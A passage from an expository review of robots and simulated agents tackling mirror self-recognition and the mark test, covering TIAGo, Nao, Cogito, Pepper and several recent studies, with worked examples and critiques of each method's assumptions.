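TIAGo learned the model g in front of the mirror, using a small neural network with 20 units in its hidden layer. The network took the seven joint angles as input and predicted where the hand would appear in the image, along with how uncertain the prediction was. For training, the robot waved its arm while the program recorded the centre of the largest moving patch in the image. Recording stopped after about 200 samples or 20 seconds.

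A second network estimated whether the movement in the image depended on the robot's own movement. Its inputs were the state and speed of the joints and how much of the image was moving in each of ten directions. Lanillos and colleagues assumed that the robot had already learned to make this estimate by watching its arm directly. The robot had never seen a mirror, but what it had learned still applied because leftward movements also look leftward in a mirror.

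The program then accumulated evidence for the answer "I am generating this". For each new observation it added two numbers to a running total:

−½ × (eᵥ²/Σᵥ + ln Σᵥ + ln 2π) + ln p(contingent).

This version is for one image coordinate, where eᵥ is the camera's prediction error. The first part is the logarithm of the observation's probability under the learned model. An observation with an error of three standard deviations is about 55 times less probable than one with an error of one standard deviation, so a few bad predictions outweigh many moderate ones. The second part is the logarithm of the contingency network's output. An output of 0.9 subtracts about 0.1 from the total, and an output of 0.01 subtracts 4.6.

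Finally, the program rescaled the result between two fixed limits and smoothed it to give a "probability of being self". Unlike the later Yale program, which compared how well "self", "animate other" and "inanimate" explained the movement, TIAGo's program tested only "self", so its answer depended on how close a match its builders required.

### TIAGo at the mirror and facing others

Lanillos and colleagues placed the robot, TIAGo, at ten random positions in front of a full-length mirror and ran the experiment ten times at each. TIAGo waved left and right, with random pauses to make the rhythm unpredictable. At first its predictions were far off. After about ten seconds of learning, the error fell and the evidence for "self" began to build.

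In the next condition, TIAGo faced a similar robot that made the same waving movements with its own random pauses. In the last, it faced an experimenter who tried to copy it.

| What the robot faced | Trials | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reflection | 100 | "self" in all |
| A similar robot, waving at other times | the same number | "other" in all |
| A person trying to copy it | not reported | "other" in all |

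When TIAGo faced the other robot, the image had no consistent relation to TIAGo's own arm, so its prediction errors stayed large after training. The person matched TIAGo's movements more closely, but even small delays lowered the probability of "self".

Unexpectedly, the program sometimes treated the other agent's hand as evidence about the robot's own arm. The robot then reduced the error by moving its arm to match the hand, which looked like imitation. Copying the other agent partly creates the match the robot is supposed to test for. This didn't lead to a wrong answer in these trials, but it is a risk when the same process moves the arm and judges whose arm is moving.

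Lanillos and colleagues listed other limits. The program could follow only one moving patch at a time, and the experiments used only the robot's arm. The robot had no model of its appearance and had not learned to connect a touch on its body with a place in the mirror, so it could not attempt the mark test. Lanillos later worked with Hoffmann and colleagues on a Nao robot that predicted how its face would look.

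They proposed that a machine could partly pass the mirror test "without being self-conscious", and said they were studying the bodily processes that underlie self-recognition.

### What prediction adds to timing

Zeng's experiment is better evidence than TIAGo's that prediction helps a robot recognize itself when several things move at once. Three arms moved simultaneously, and the robots could tell them apart by angle, which would have been difficult by timing. Each TIAGo trial contained either a mirror or another agent, so the robot only had to decide whether one moving thing was itself.

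TIAGo's success in telling itself apart from a similar robot is weaker evidence for prediction than it seems. The two robots made the same movements at different times, so a program that checked only timing should also have rejected the other robot. Stoytchev's program had already used timing to reject a second recording of the same arm. A harder test would have both robots start together and move in different directions.

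Programs based on timing handle changes in viewing angle better than programs that predict the hand's place in the image. The delay between a motor command and the movement the robot sees is the same wherever the mirror stands, so Nico could learn from a direct view of its arm and then classify a reflection. A predictive program has to learn again whenever the mirror moves. TIAGo had to do this, and it learned quickly enough to succeed from all ten positions.

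### The perfect imitator

Prediction makes a robot harder to fool with a slightly late copy of its movements. If TIAGo's hand crosses the image at 200 pixels per second and a person copies it a quarter of a second late, then in the middle of each wave the person's hand will be 50 pixels behind where an exact copy would be.

The network can't learn to correct for this lag, because it predicts the hand's position from the joint angles alone. When the robot's arm passes through a given position on the way left, the person's hand is 50 pixels too far right, and on the way back it is 50 pixels too far left. The same arm position therefore corresponds to two hand positions in the image, 100 pixels apart, and a single prediction cannot match both.

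With a lag of a fiftieth of a second, the error shrinks to four pixels, which the robot could easily mistake for noise in its own arm or camera, and with no lag the error disappears. Lanillos and colleagues accepted that TIAGo would classify an agent that moved in perfect sync with it as itself. They added that people, too, feel in control of an arm that moves exactly as they intend.

That is a reasonable defence of the program as a model of human perception, but it means accepting that prediction doesn't solve the problem. A perfect imitator could even stand anywhere in view, because TIAGo would learn where the imitator's hand appeared. Hart's geometric method could in principle do better, since it requires the hand to appear where a flat mirror would show it.

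No person could copy random movements perfectly. Another robot could if it received the same commands at the same time, which might happen if both robots ran the same program on synchronised clocks. The robots would then need a cue other than movement to tell themselves apart, or they would have to choose different movements.

### A simulated agent that avoids mirrors

*The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (Bauermeister and Lanillos, 2022) used active inference to study the discomfort that children often show when they begin to recognise themselves. The experiment was a computer simulation, with no robot, camera or physical mirror. An agent chose between looking at a mirror, a blank wall and a video of someone else's face.

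In the agent's hierarchical model, a slowly changing upper level represented its mood and a faster lower level represented facial expressions. The upper level also held "valence", a measure of the agent's confidence in its own plans. Bauermeister and Lanillos called the strength of the link between mood and expected expression "meta-awareness", and set it by hand.

They ran each version for eight trials, starting with a sad agent. With low meta-awareness, the agent watched the video and then went to the mirror. It unexpectedly saw itself frown, and its valence fell. It returned to the mirror later, after its mood had improved. With high meta-awareness, the agent expected to see a sad face and avoided the mirror for longer.

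Bauermeister and Lanillos programmed the agent to prefer seeing itself happy or neutral, and to pay attention to its own expression whenever it looked in the mirror. Those settings lead fairly directly to the agent avoiding the mirror when it is also confident that it is sad. The simulation clearly expresses one hypothesis about why people avoid mirrors, but the agent never had to work out that the reflection was its own.

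### From movements to effects and poses

More recent programs handle robots with many parts or little information about their own shape. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, simulated an agent that sends control signals at random and identifies which objects respond. For each object, the program compares the average change after a signal with the average change without one. It then shuffles the record of signals many times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

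For example, suppose a drone moves one metre on each of five occasions when the agent sends a signal, and stays still on five occasions when it doesn't. There are 252 ways to assign five signals to ten occasions, and only two of them separate the movements from the pauses completely. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is therefore 2/252, or about 0.8%. Because the signals are chosen at random, as in Stoytchev's experiment, this is also good evidence that the signals cause the movements.

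Sun and colleagues included four tasks with a simulated mirror, and counted both the agent's real parts and their reflections as correct answers. At the strictest statistical threshold, accuracy ranged from 87.1% for the joints of a robotic arm to 99.9% for a group of lights. They concluded that the method could "in part" pass the mirror test. But an agent that gives a drone and its reflection the same label hasn't recognised the reflection as an image, and it would need to tell the two apart because only the real drone can crash.

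Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, went furthest in replacing timing. They placed a fixed camera, instead of a mirror, in front of a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Their program compares the robot's joint angles and heading with the outlines of two bodies in a single video frame, and chooses the outline that fits better.

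The training data didn't label which outline was the robot's. The program learned from the fact that one of the bodies in the current frame must fit the current joint angles, while bodies in frames from other moments usually won't. On new frames, it chose correctly 99.69% of the time when the other body was a real person, and 99.50% of the time when it was an identical robot in simulation. General-purpose AI models given the joint angles and the same scene did little better than chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose correctly only 43% of the time when the other body was a person.

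The robot then learned a three-dimensional model of its body from the outlines it had chosen, and used that model to reach for a small lamp, succeeding in 44 of 50 attempts. When Chen and colleagues swapped some of the outlines used for training, the model began to include a faint copy of the other agent.

The identical-robot result is stronger evidence for prediction than TIAGo's, because the program could not use timing. But its choice was also easier, because one of the two outlines was always its own. The simulation paired the robots' poses at random, so the two rarely looked alike. The program does not use a body's position or apparent size, and it processes each frame separately. A twin with the same pose and heading would therefore match just as well, even if it reached that pose ten seconds late, whereas a program that checked timing would reject it.

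## A Nao robot reaches for a mark on its face

The robots that predicted their own movements could tell their reflection from other agents, but none of them had to find a mark. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on Nao, a commercial humanoid robot a little under 60 cm tall. They released their paper in November 2020, and a journal published it two months later. Their experiment is closer to Gallup's test than any earlier one because the robot looks in a mirror, finds something unusual on its face and reaches towards it.

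### What a subject has to do

Robert Mitchell, the psychologist whose argument Gold and Scassellati adopted, proposed two theories of the mark test in 1993. Under the first, a subject will probably pass if it has kinaesthetic-visual matching and understands that mirrors reflect whatever is in front of them. Under the second, a subject will pass if and only if it understands mirrors, knows that objects continue to exist when out of sight, and recognises a hand as part of a body even when it sees the hand alone.

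Hoffmann and colleagues found both theories too abstract to build from. Each ability is hard to test for, and even a perfect match between having the abilities and passing would not explain what happens between looking in the mirror and touching the mark. They drew up a process instead, with three main stages (recognising oneself, detecting the mark and reaching for it) and several prerequisites. Written out in full, it requires a subject to:

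1. treat the mirror as something that reflects what is in front of it;
2. take the image to be its own;
3. know how its face normally looks;
4. notice that the face in the mirror looks different;
5. be moved to do something about it;
6. bring a hand to the right place on its head.

A subject can complete the second step using appearance, timing or both. If it uses timing, it needs only a memory of its face, not a picture of its whole body.

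The list also makes the objection to evidence from trained animals, such as Epstein's pigeons, more precise. An animal can learn to touch marks for a reward without recognising itself or knowing how it should look.

Hoffmann and colleagues described several possibilities for the last step. The subject might plan the whole reach from a look at the mark, steer its hand by watching it in the mirror, or get its hand roughly to the right place and then search by touch. Psychologists used to think that infants learn to reach by looking back and forth between hand and target, but newer evidence suggests that they keep looking at the target. If infants do the same at a mirror, they have to work out where the mark is on their head from its place in the image before they start reaching.

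Touch may help them learn this conversion. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to a 2015 experiment in which Chang and colleagues shone a high-power laser on macaques' faces, so that the monkeys could feel the spot as well as see it in the mirror. After this training the monkeys did better on the mark test, which macaques normally fail.

### Predicting the unmarked face

Hoffmann and colleagues worked mostly on the third and fourth steps and compared two neural networks that predict how the robot's face should look.

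One was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. It compresses an image into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to store every pixel, so the network has to learn what its training images have in common. An autoencoder trained only on one unmarked face becomes good at rebuilding that face. Given a picture of the face with a sticker on the forehead, it should return something close to the same face without the sticker. Subtracting one picture from the other then leaves the sticker.

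The other network had only the second half of this design, the decoder. It took two angles as input, the turn and tilt of the robot's head, and drew the face the robot should see in the mirror. It never received the camera image, so the mark could not affect its prediction. An autoencoder does take the image as input and may copy a faint version of the mark into its output. The two networks did about equally well in simulation, and Hoffmann and colleagues used only the decoder in their trials with real robots.

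Both networks learned by reducing the same error,

L = (1/N) × Σ(I − Î)².

Here, I is the brightness of a pixel in the camera image, Î is the brightness the network predicted, and N is the number of pixels. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the simulated tests, Hoffmann and colleagues collected 1,300 mirror images of a Nao that moved its head by up to five degrees in each direction, and trained the networks on 80% of them. On the remaining images, the error settled at 0.01. The square root of that is 0.1, so a typical prediction was off by about a tenth of the full brightness range.

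### Separating a mark from an ordinary mistake

With errors of that size, the program could not simply pick the pixels it had predicted worst. The robot's eyes, its mouth and the shine on its plastic are hard to predict even when nobody has marked the face. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore had the program measure how wrong its predictions usually were at each pixel, as a mean error μ and a variance σ². It then scored each pixel of a new image by

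(|I − Î| − μ) / σ².

A pixel scores highly if its error is much larger than usual for that part of the face. The following invented values compare a forehead pixel under a sticker with an eye pixel reflecting light.

| | Forehead, under the sticker | Eye, catching the light |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted brightness | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Observed brightness | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Error | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Usual error, μ | 0.02 | 0.15 |
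| Variance, σ² | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Score | 700 | 20 |

The eye has the larger error, but the sticker scores 35 times as high because the forehead is normally easy to predict. Hoffmann and colleagues call the score a Mahalanobis distance, which usually divides by the standard deviation instead of the variance. That would give the sticker a score of 14 and the eye a score of 2.

They also tried setting every variance to 1, which would give the two pixels in the example similar scores of 0.28 and 0.20. Large parts of the face then stood out, and the program could not isolate the mark. Estimating which parts of the face were unpredictable therefore mattered at least as much as predicting the face well.

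The program kept the pixels that scored above a fixed threshold, ignored patches of fewer than 30 pixels, and identified the mark as the patch that stood out most.

### How well the program found marks

For the simulated test, Hoffmann and colleagues added a coloured patch of 14 by 14 pixels at a random place in each of the roughly 260 held-out images. They scored each detection by the share of the detected area that lay on the mark. If the program picked out 100 pixels and 80 of them were on the mark, the score was 0.8. Missing part of the mark did not lower the score, so a detection of 40 pixels entirely inside the 196-pixel patch would score a perfect 1. That is reasonable here because the robot only needs a point to aim at.

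They also published examples with a hexagonal mark, a bar, and sticky notes of different sizes and colours. The mark stood out most in every example, though the edges of the face stood out a little too, and the eyes sometimes interfered with detection.

Every image in the simulated test had a mark, and Hoffmann and colleagues reported no trials with an unmarked face. Their scores therefore don't show how often the program would find a mark that wasn't there. This matters because a robot that raised its hand to its face whenever it looked in a mirror would also reach for some marks.

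### From a point in the image to a pose

Once the program had found the mark, a small network with about 85 adjustable numbers converted the mark's position in the image into joint angles. The network had two inputs (the mark's horizontal and vertical position), ten units in the middle, and five outputs. Two outputs turned and tilted the head, and the other three moved the left shoulder and elbow.

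To train the network, the builders manually moved the robot's head and left arm into poses that brought the hand close to a mark, recorded the joint angles, and repeated this for marks in different places. The network learned to fill in the poses between these examples.

The robot never worked out where on its head the mark was, so it skipped the conversion that Hoffmann and colleagues consider so puzzling in infants. But what it learned holds only for one arrangement of robot and mirror. If someone moved the mirror back until the face looked half as wide, a mark on the edge of the cheek would appear where a mark halfway to the nose used to be, and the hand would go to the wrong place even if the program still detected the mark. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the robot at a fixed distance from the mirror, and warned that a mark outside the face could send the arm somewhere unintended.

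A robot could learn more of this step for itself. Hoffmann and colleagues described a 2007 model by Fuke, Ogino and Asada, in which a robot learns how its arm movements shift its hand in the camera image. When the hand moves out of sight to touch the face, the robot uses what it learned to estimate where the hand would appear in the image, and links that position with the touch it senses. A robot trained this way would have a map of its own face before it saw a mirror.

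### Three examples on each of two robots

For the test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the decoder on 800 mirror images of a standard red Nao. They then stuck notes of various colours and sizes on the robot's face, moving the note after every reach. They published pictures from three trials, in which the robot detected the note and moved its hand to it.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a second Nao that looked very different, with custom covers and a pressure-sensitive skin over its face. They used another mirror, retrained the networks from scratch, and showed three more successful reaches. The method evidently works for more than one face, though each robot had to learn its own. The program did not use the pressure-sensitive skin, so neither robot could correct its aim by feeling where its hand had landed.

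Hoffmann and colleagues gave no count of successes and failures for either robot, and described this part of their evaluation as qualitative. The six published examples show that the whole process, from camera to hand, can work, but not how often it does. Gold and Scassellati's 20 runs and the 100 mirror trials with TIAGo are much better evidence of reliability, although those robots had an easier task.

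### What the robot learned and what its builders supplied

| Step | How the Nao managed it |
|---|---|
| Treating the mirror as a mirror | Supplied: the builders fixed the robot in front of it and trained both networks on reflections |
| Taking the image to be its own | Assumed |
| Knowing how its face normally looks | Learned from images of the unmarked face |
| Noticing a difference | Calculated from what it had learned, with a threshold set by the builders |
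| Being moved to respond | Supplied: the program reached for whatever it detected |
| Bringing a hand to the place | Learned from poses that the builders set by hand |

The second assumption is the most important. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that they assumed the robot could already identify itself in the mirror by cues other than appearance, and cited the TIAGo work as an example of how. They did not connect the two programs. The Nao learned what a certain face looks like, but the people who put it in front of the mirror supplied the fact that the face was its own.

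A Nao would probably respond to a second Nao of the same model as if it were its own reflection. Suppose the builders replaced the mirror with a window and placed an identical robot behind it, where the reflection used to appear, with a sticky note on its forehead. If the second robot held its head at about the same angle, the first robot's program would find the same difference in the same place, and the first robot would reach for its own clean forehead. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that an animal's reach should not count as a pass if it came from the same mistake. A program like TIAGo's could prevent the error by first checking whether the image moved with the robot.

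The robot also had no motive for touching the mark. It reached because its program sent every detected position to the arm, and it would have reached for its foot in the same way if the builders had trained those poses. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that using novelty as the trigger was their own assumption, based on studies of human attention.

They concluded that their robot passes the test, "albeit side-stepping some of the components needed by engineering them", and called the detection of the mark their main contribution. They considered it debatable how closely their networks resemble anything in the brain. They thought the mark test is useful for studying how a subject passes, rather than just whether it does, because an engineer can make a robot pass in many ways.

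They also had doubts about the test as given to infants and animals. A spot of rouge stands out on any face, so a child may reach for it without comparing the image to a memory of its own face. In that case the test would mostly measure whether a child can use a mirror to reach for a target on its head. They suggested separating the two explanations by showing people a face other than their own in the mirror.

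### How infants and animals reach

Hoffmann and colleagues could not tell which of the possible ways of reaching subjects use, because psychologists usually record only whether a subject touched the mark. They asked for much more detailed measurements, including where the subject looks, how long the reach takes, how accurate it is, whether the head moves to help, and whether the hand searches by touch after a miss. They also wanted to know whether subjects first test the mirror by moving and watching the image.

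One item on their list, which cheek the child touches, could separate self-recognition from behavior that only looks like it. A mark on a child's right cheek appears on the right side of the mirror. A child who took the image for another person would see the mark on that person's left cheek, and might check its own left cheek. Touching the wrong cheek would therefore suggest that the child was thinking of someone else, but touching the marked cheek would be less informative, since children often copy a person opposite them as if looking in a mirror.

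They also proposed using distorting mirrors. If a child steers its hand by watching the reflection, a mirror that stretches the image should disturb the movement. If the child instead notes that the mark is just above the nose and reaches from memory, the distortion should matter much less. Comparing reaches for a mark with reaches for a buzzing disc on the same spot, or with touching the nose on request, would help isolate what the mirror contributes.

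Researchers have since done some of this work. UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes an experiment in which toddlers about 14 months old reached up to touch small vibrating discs that researchers had put on their foreheads and cheeks. The toddlers also did this facing a mirror, and then took the standard mark test. Those who had practised touching their faces recognised themselves earlier. This fits the idea that touch teaches children to link places in the mirror with places on the face, and the Nao had nothing comparable. Asai, Ban and Mugitani likewise treat the mark test as a source of spontaneous reaching movements, regardless of what it shows about self-recognition.

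### A learned reason to touch a sticker

Hoffmann and colleagues hoped that the prediction error itself would make a later robot reach, without a separate instruction. They mentioned an experiment in which people made small involuntary movements that reduced a conflict between their senses, and thought a mark on the face might provoke a reach in a similar way. Active inference, the theory behind the TIAGo program, is one way to build such a robot.

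Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, did so for touch in a simulated infant. Programmers usually fix the preferred sensations of this kind of agent in advance, but here the agent learned them. Its "self-prior" records how often it has had each combination of sensations, and the agent acts to make its sensations familiar.

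In the simpler of two simulations, the agent's right hand moves among five positions, the middle three of which lie over touch sensors on its left arm. The hand sets off whichever sensor it covers, and a sticker constantly sets off the sensor beneath it. At the start, every combination of touch and hand position is equally familiar, and the agent ignores a sticker. It then moves at random for 10,000 steps with no sticker and learns that it feels a touch only where its hand is.

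Kim and colleagues then put a sticker at position 1 while the hand was at position 4, off the other end of the arm. The agent felt a touch with no hand there, which it had never experienced, and it moved its hand to the sticker. The arithmetic behind this choice is simple. Because this agent knows exactly what each action will do, the cost of each future step is −ln P, where P is the familiarity of the sensations it expects. Suppose that feeling a touch at position 1 with the hand also there has a familiarity of 0.2, and that any touch away from the hand has one of 0.0001. The costs are then about 1.6 and 9.2. The agent plans four steps ahead:

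- staying at position 4 costs 9.2 four times, or 36.8;
- moving to position 1, which takes three steps, and remaining there costs 9.2 + 9.2 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 21.6.

The agent strongly favours the plan with the better score. In this version it can't remove the sticker, and reaching helps only because a hand on the sticker makes the touch feel normal.

Kim and colleagues then left the sticker at position 3 for another 20,000 random steps. The agent got used to it and no longer reached for a sticker there, but it still reached for one at position 1. The same rule therefore produced different behaviour after different experience, unlike a fixed instruction to touch stickers.

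In the second simulation, the agent had a jointed right arm and a grid of 80 by 30 touch sensors on its left forearm. It could remove a sticker by keeping its hand on it for ten consecutive steps. After 2,000 practice episodes, it reached for the sticker, stayed in contact and removed it. The main results are the average free energy over 64 runs, not a count of successful reaches. This average fell as the agent reached and fell further once the sticker was gone. The builders also had more control over what felt familiar in this simulation, because they included a sticker in only about 5% of the episodes used to train the self-prior.

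This gives the agent part of the motive that the Nao lacked. Kim and colleagues did not tell the agent that stickers were bad or that it should touch them, and it learned for itself what its arm normally felt like. But they did give it the general preference for familiar sensations, and they left out competing motives such as hunger and curiosity. It is not known whether infants touch a mark for this reason. A curious child might touch it because it is new, and the first reach would look the same in either case.

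The simulated agent felt the sticker directly on its own arm, so it never had to work out whose body the sticker was on. The simulation involved no mirror, vision or face. Kim and colleagues compared it to a 1986 experiment in which a researcher placed a silent toy on the body of a blind infant.

They expect the same principle to work with vision, but a mirror would make the mark easier to avoid. An agent can get away from a sticker on its arm only by covering or removing it. If it saw an unfamiliar mark on a face in a mirror, it could restore a familiar view by looking elsewhere, much as Bauermeister and Lanillos's simulated agent avoided the mirror when it expected to see itself sad. It would prefer to wipe its forehead only if it predicted that moving its own hand would change the face in the mirror, which requires the link between image and body that the Nao's builders assumed.

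## Mirror tests passed by symbolic reasoning: Cogito and Pepper

The builders of the Nao assumed that it could identify the face in the mirror as its own. Two other groups had a robot reach that conclusion by reasoning in explicit sentences. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord gave a robot called Cogito logical premises from which a program could prove "I have a mark". At the University of Palermo, Arianna Pipitone and Antonio Chella had Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, talk to itself about the robot it saw in the mirror.

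### Cogito's seven premises

Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues published Cogito's premises in 2015, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*. They used a logic called the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus, which has symbols for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires and intends, and for when events happen. In plain English, the premises are:

1. Imitation: if I see another agent perform the same action as me, at the same time, on two occasions, I know that it is my mirror reflection.
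2. Wave Left: I know that I wave left at time t₁, and I can perceive it.
3. Wave Right: I know that I wave right at time t₂, and I can perceive it.
4. Mirror Physics: if I see a red splotch on another agent's head and believe that agent is my reflection, I believe that I have a red splotch too.
5. Wipe Action: I know that wiping my forehead will remove the splotch.
6. Planning: if I intend to end some state of affairs and know that an action of mine would end it, I intend to perform that action.
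7. No Splotch: I do not want the splotch.

Mirror Physics carries the robot from a fact about the image to a fact about itself. Slightly shortened, its formal version is

P(I, now, splotched(a)) ∧ B(I, now, mirror(I, a)) → B(I, now, splotched(I*)).

P stands for perceiving, B for believing and a for any agent in view. The star marks a belief held in the first person, which differs from a belief about someone who happens to be oneself. The philosopher John Perry illustrated the difference in a 1979 essay. He had followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, who turned out to be Perry himself. He had believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he checked his own trolley only once he thought "I am making a mess". Similarly, Cogito has no reason to wipe its own forehead until it believes that it itself has the splotch.

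### From two waves to a wiped forehead

The proof then runs as follows:

1. I waved left at t₁, and so did the figure in front of me.
2. I waved right at t₂, and so did the figure.
3. By Imitation, the figure is my reflection.
4. The figure has a red splotch on its head.
5. By Mirror Physics, I have a red splotch.
6. I intend to be rid of it, and wiping my forehead would remove it, so by Planning I intend to wipe my forehead.

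Cogito did not have to search for most of this proof, because the programmers named the rule and premises for almost every step in the part of the script that Bringsjord and colleagues printed. They used an automated theorem prover to infer the splotch from the reflection, but gave it exactly the three statements it needed. The script also retrieves from memory the intention to remove the splotch, without showing how the robot got from not wanting the splotch to that intention.

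Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that Cogito could "provably pass" the mirror test. But a proof guarantees its conclusion only if all its premises are true, and the premise Imitation is sometimes false. A second robot behind a window could fool Cogito, as it could the Nao. If that robot waves at t₁ and t₂, choosing left or right by coin toss, it will match Cogito both times in one case out of four, and Cogito will then "know" that the other robot is its reflection. Nico and TIAGo would soon have rejected such a robot as their reflection, because they kept gathering evidence and could revise their answer.

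Programmers also have to decide what "same" means in Imitation before the reasoning starts. A left wave in a mirror looks like another robot's right wave, so the two count as the same action only if the vision software describes them by their side of the image, which is the right choice for a mirror.

Readers can check formal premises, and the printed ones need some corrections. Both halves of each wave premise are about the robot's own wave, so they would only let Cogito prove that it is its own reflection. Imitation does not require t₁ and t₂ to differ, so a single matching wave would be enough. No Splotch includes a clause under which the robot always believes it has no splotch, which contradicts what it concludes at the mirror. These errors are easy to fix, and the simulation probably used a corrected version of the wave premises, because its script applies Imitation to the other agent.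 But the errors show that "provably" applies only to what follows from the premises as written.

Bringsjord and colleagues described the premises as those used "in a simulation of Cogito", and promised to demonstrate the mirror test at the conference where they presented the paper. The website of their group, the RAIR Lab, refers to a robot that passed. Neither account gives the number of trials. The proof comes out the same every time, but the robot's perception may not, so the number would help in assessing it. Cogito's perceptual task was easier than the Nao's, because its premises treat "red-splotched" as something it can see directly, so it needed no memory of its unmarked face.

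### How Pepper talks to itself

In *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) presented their method as an alternative to kinaesthetic-visual matching, which earlier robots had used. Pepper converts what it senses into words, reasons about them by talking to itself, and infers whether the robot in the mirror is itself.

Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020), in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*, had already described how Pepper's inner speech works, using a table with fruit and cutlery on it:

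1. The vision software recognises an apple and produces the labels "apple", "round" and "green".
2. The labels join a queue in a short-term store for speech, which serves as an inner ear. "Apple" is first in the queue, so the program handles it first.
3. A control program looks up "apple" in long-term memory and forms the phrase "apple is a fruit".
4. The phrase goes back to the inner ear as new input. Pepper can do this silently or speak the phrase aloud and hear it.
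5. The returning phrase prompts another search of memory. Oranges are also fruit, so Pepper produces "orange is a fruit" and expects to find an orange.
6. Pepper looks for an orange. When the camera finds one, the label "orange" enters the loop.

Pepper's expectation of an orange came from a hand-written rule about members of the same category. The next word, "knife", comes from a small neural network that learned during training which objects tend to appear together, such as fruit and cutlery.

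The program can also apply the loop to the robot itself. It has a separate channel for the robot's body, emotions, beliefs and intentions, and a phrase in the inner ear can create expectations about these as well as about the table.

The same loop could handle a mirror, as in this invented example. The camera supplies "a robot is raising its arm", and the joint sensors supply "I am raising my arm". Pepper combines these into "that robot moves when I move". When this phrase returns to the inner ear, it retrieves a stored fact, "a reflection moves when its owner moves", and Pepper produces "that robot is my reflection". After another pass through the loop, Pepper produces "that robot is me".

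In this example, Pepper still compares its movement with the movement it sees, but it does so in words. Words make it easier to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a remark from a person in the room, but they lose detail. The phrase "raising its arm" describes both an exact reflection and a slightly late copy, which TIAGo could tell apart.

### What the loop adds

Using one conclusion as input for the next is a standard method in automated reasoning. Cogito's script does something similar when it stores the result "know-other-is-me" in a table called "mind" and retrieves it for the next step. Chella and Pipitone had earlier described part of Pepper's loop in event calculus, the family of logic that Cogito's also belongs to. Pepper would presumably reach the same answer about the mirror if it drew the same inferences without putting them into words.

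A system that learns can benefit from hearing its own words. Chella and colleagues cite a simulation by Clowes and Morse in which a neural network produced words for actions, such as "left" and "grab". Simulated agents that received these words back as input mastered their task in fewer generations than agents that did not. But Pepper's rules for linguistic expectations were fixed in advance, so this benefit does not carry over directly to Pepper.

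Pipitone and Chella compared Pepper with and without inner speech in a different task, setting a table with a person. The experiment, described in *What robots want?*, had a single participant. In some trials, the person's request conflicted with the etiquette rules Pepper had been given. According to Freethink's *We can now hear an AI robot's thought process*, Pepper completed 26 of 30 such dilemmas when it talked through them aloud and 18 of 30 when it did not.

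That difference is sizeable, but it may not show that inner speech improved Pepper's reasoning. The person could hear the reasoning and respond to it, so some of the gain probably came from human help. A comparison at the mirror would need to give both versions of Pepper the same facts and rules, and let only one take its own sentences back in as input.

A listener cannot tell from Pepper's speech alone how the robot produced it. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021), a later study of how people react to a robot that thinks aloud, used a simplified program with fixed dialogue turns so that all participants would judge the same conversation. Freethink pointed out that the researchers had trained Pepper to give every explanation in the table-setting demonstration.

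### What the programmers supplied

| | Cogito | Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | The premises, the symbol "I", the names of actions and most of the order of the proof | The vocabulary, the grammar, a store of facts and the rules for forming expectations |
| Learned beforehand | Nothing, in the published simulation | Which objects tend to appear together |
| Worked out at the time | That the figure is its reflection, that it has a splotch and that it should wipe its forehead | What to say next, what to look for and whether the robot in the mirror is itself |

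Chella and colleagues acknowledged that the rules for linguistic expectations were "hard coded" and that their model assumed the robot had already acquired language. Unlike the Nao, Cogito had a reason to touch the mark, but the programmers supplied that too, as the premise No Splotch.

### Which body "I" refers to

Even if the reasoning in both robots is sound, it may leave out how the symbol "I" comes to refer to one particular body. Suppose a technician connects Cogito's reasoning program to the camera and movement record of a second robot, but leaves the program in control of Cogito's arm. The second robot waves at a mirror and sees a splotch. The program runs the same proof, derives "I have a red splotch" and sends Cogito's hand to Cogito's clean forehead. Every step of the proof is valid, but the wiring is wrong, and the premises don't describe the wiring.

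Bringsjord and colleagues explained that the logic is designed to keep first-person beliefs separate from beliefs about named or described individuals, so a robot that believes "I have a splotch" cannot deduce from this that "Cogito has a splotch". This is consistent with Perry's point about the shopper, but it also means that something outside the logic has to determine which robot is "I".

Brody, Barham and colleagues (2016), in *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed tying a robot's symbol for itself to an equivalent of efference copy, the copy of a motor command that the brain uses to predict the results of a movement. A robot could use a program like Nico's to decide which body is its own, and a set of rules like Cogito's to work out what follows from that.

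It would be unfair to demand that a robot establish the whole connection for itself, since people don't choose which body their nerves run to either. But a person can discover that a hand they took for their own belongs to someone else, while Cogito's premises give it no way to discover that the waves in its record were another robot's.

Bringsjord replies that he builds machines to pass well-defined tests and does not believe that any of them is self-conscious. This makes the work more useful as a study of the test than of the robot. The RAIR Lab presents Cogito as part of an inquiry into how expressive a system's knowledge representation must be before it can do the tasks associated with self-awareness. Giving the robot its premises is legitimate for that purpose, and the list of premises is itself a result because it gives one sufficient combination.

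Chella claims more. He and his colleagues argue that inner speech has a real function in human self-awareness, so a robot that has it models part of how people come to know themselves. They suggest four ways in which it might work:

- people repeat to themselves what others have said about them, and accept or correct it;
- they treat a question such as "What did I just do?" as a problem to talk through;
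- putting a feeling into words gives them some distance from it, which makes it easier to observe;
- a large vocabulary lets them distinguish states they would otherwise run together, such as anger and disappointment.

The psychologist Alain Morin, one of Chella's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM that the inner voice acts like "a little internal mirror".

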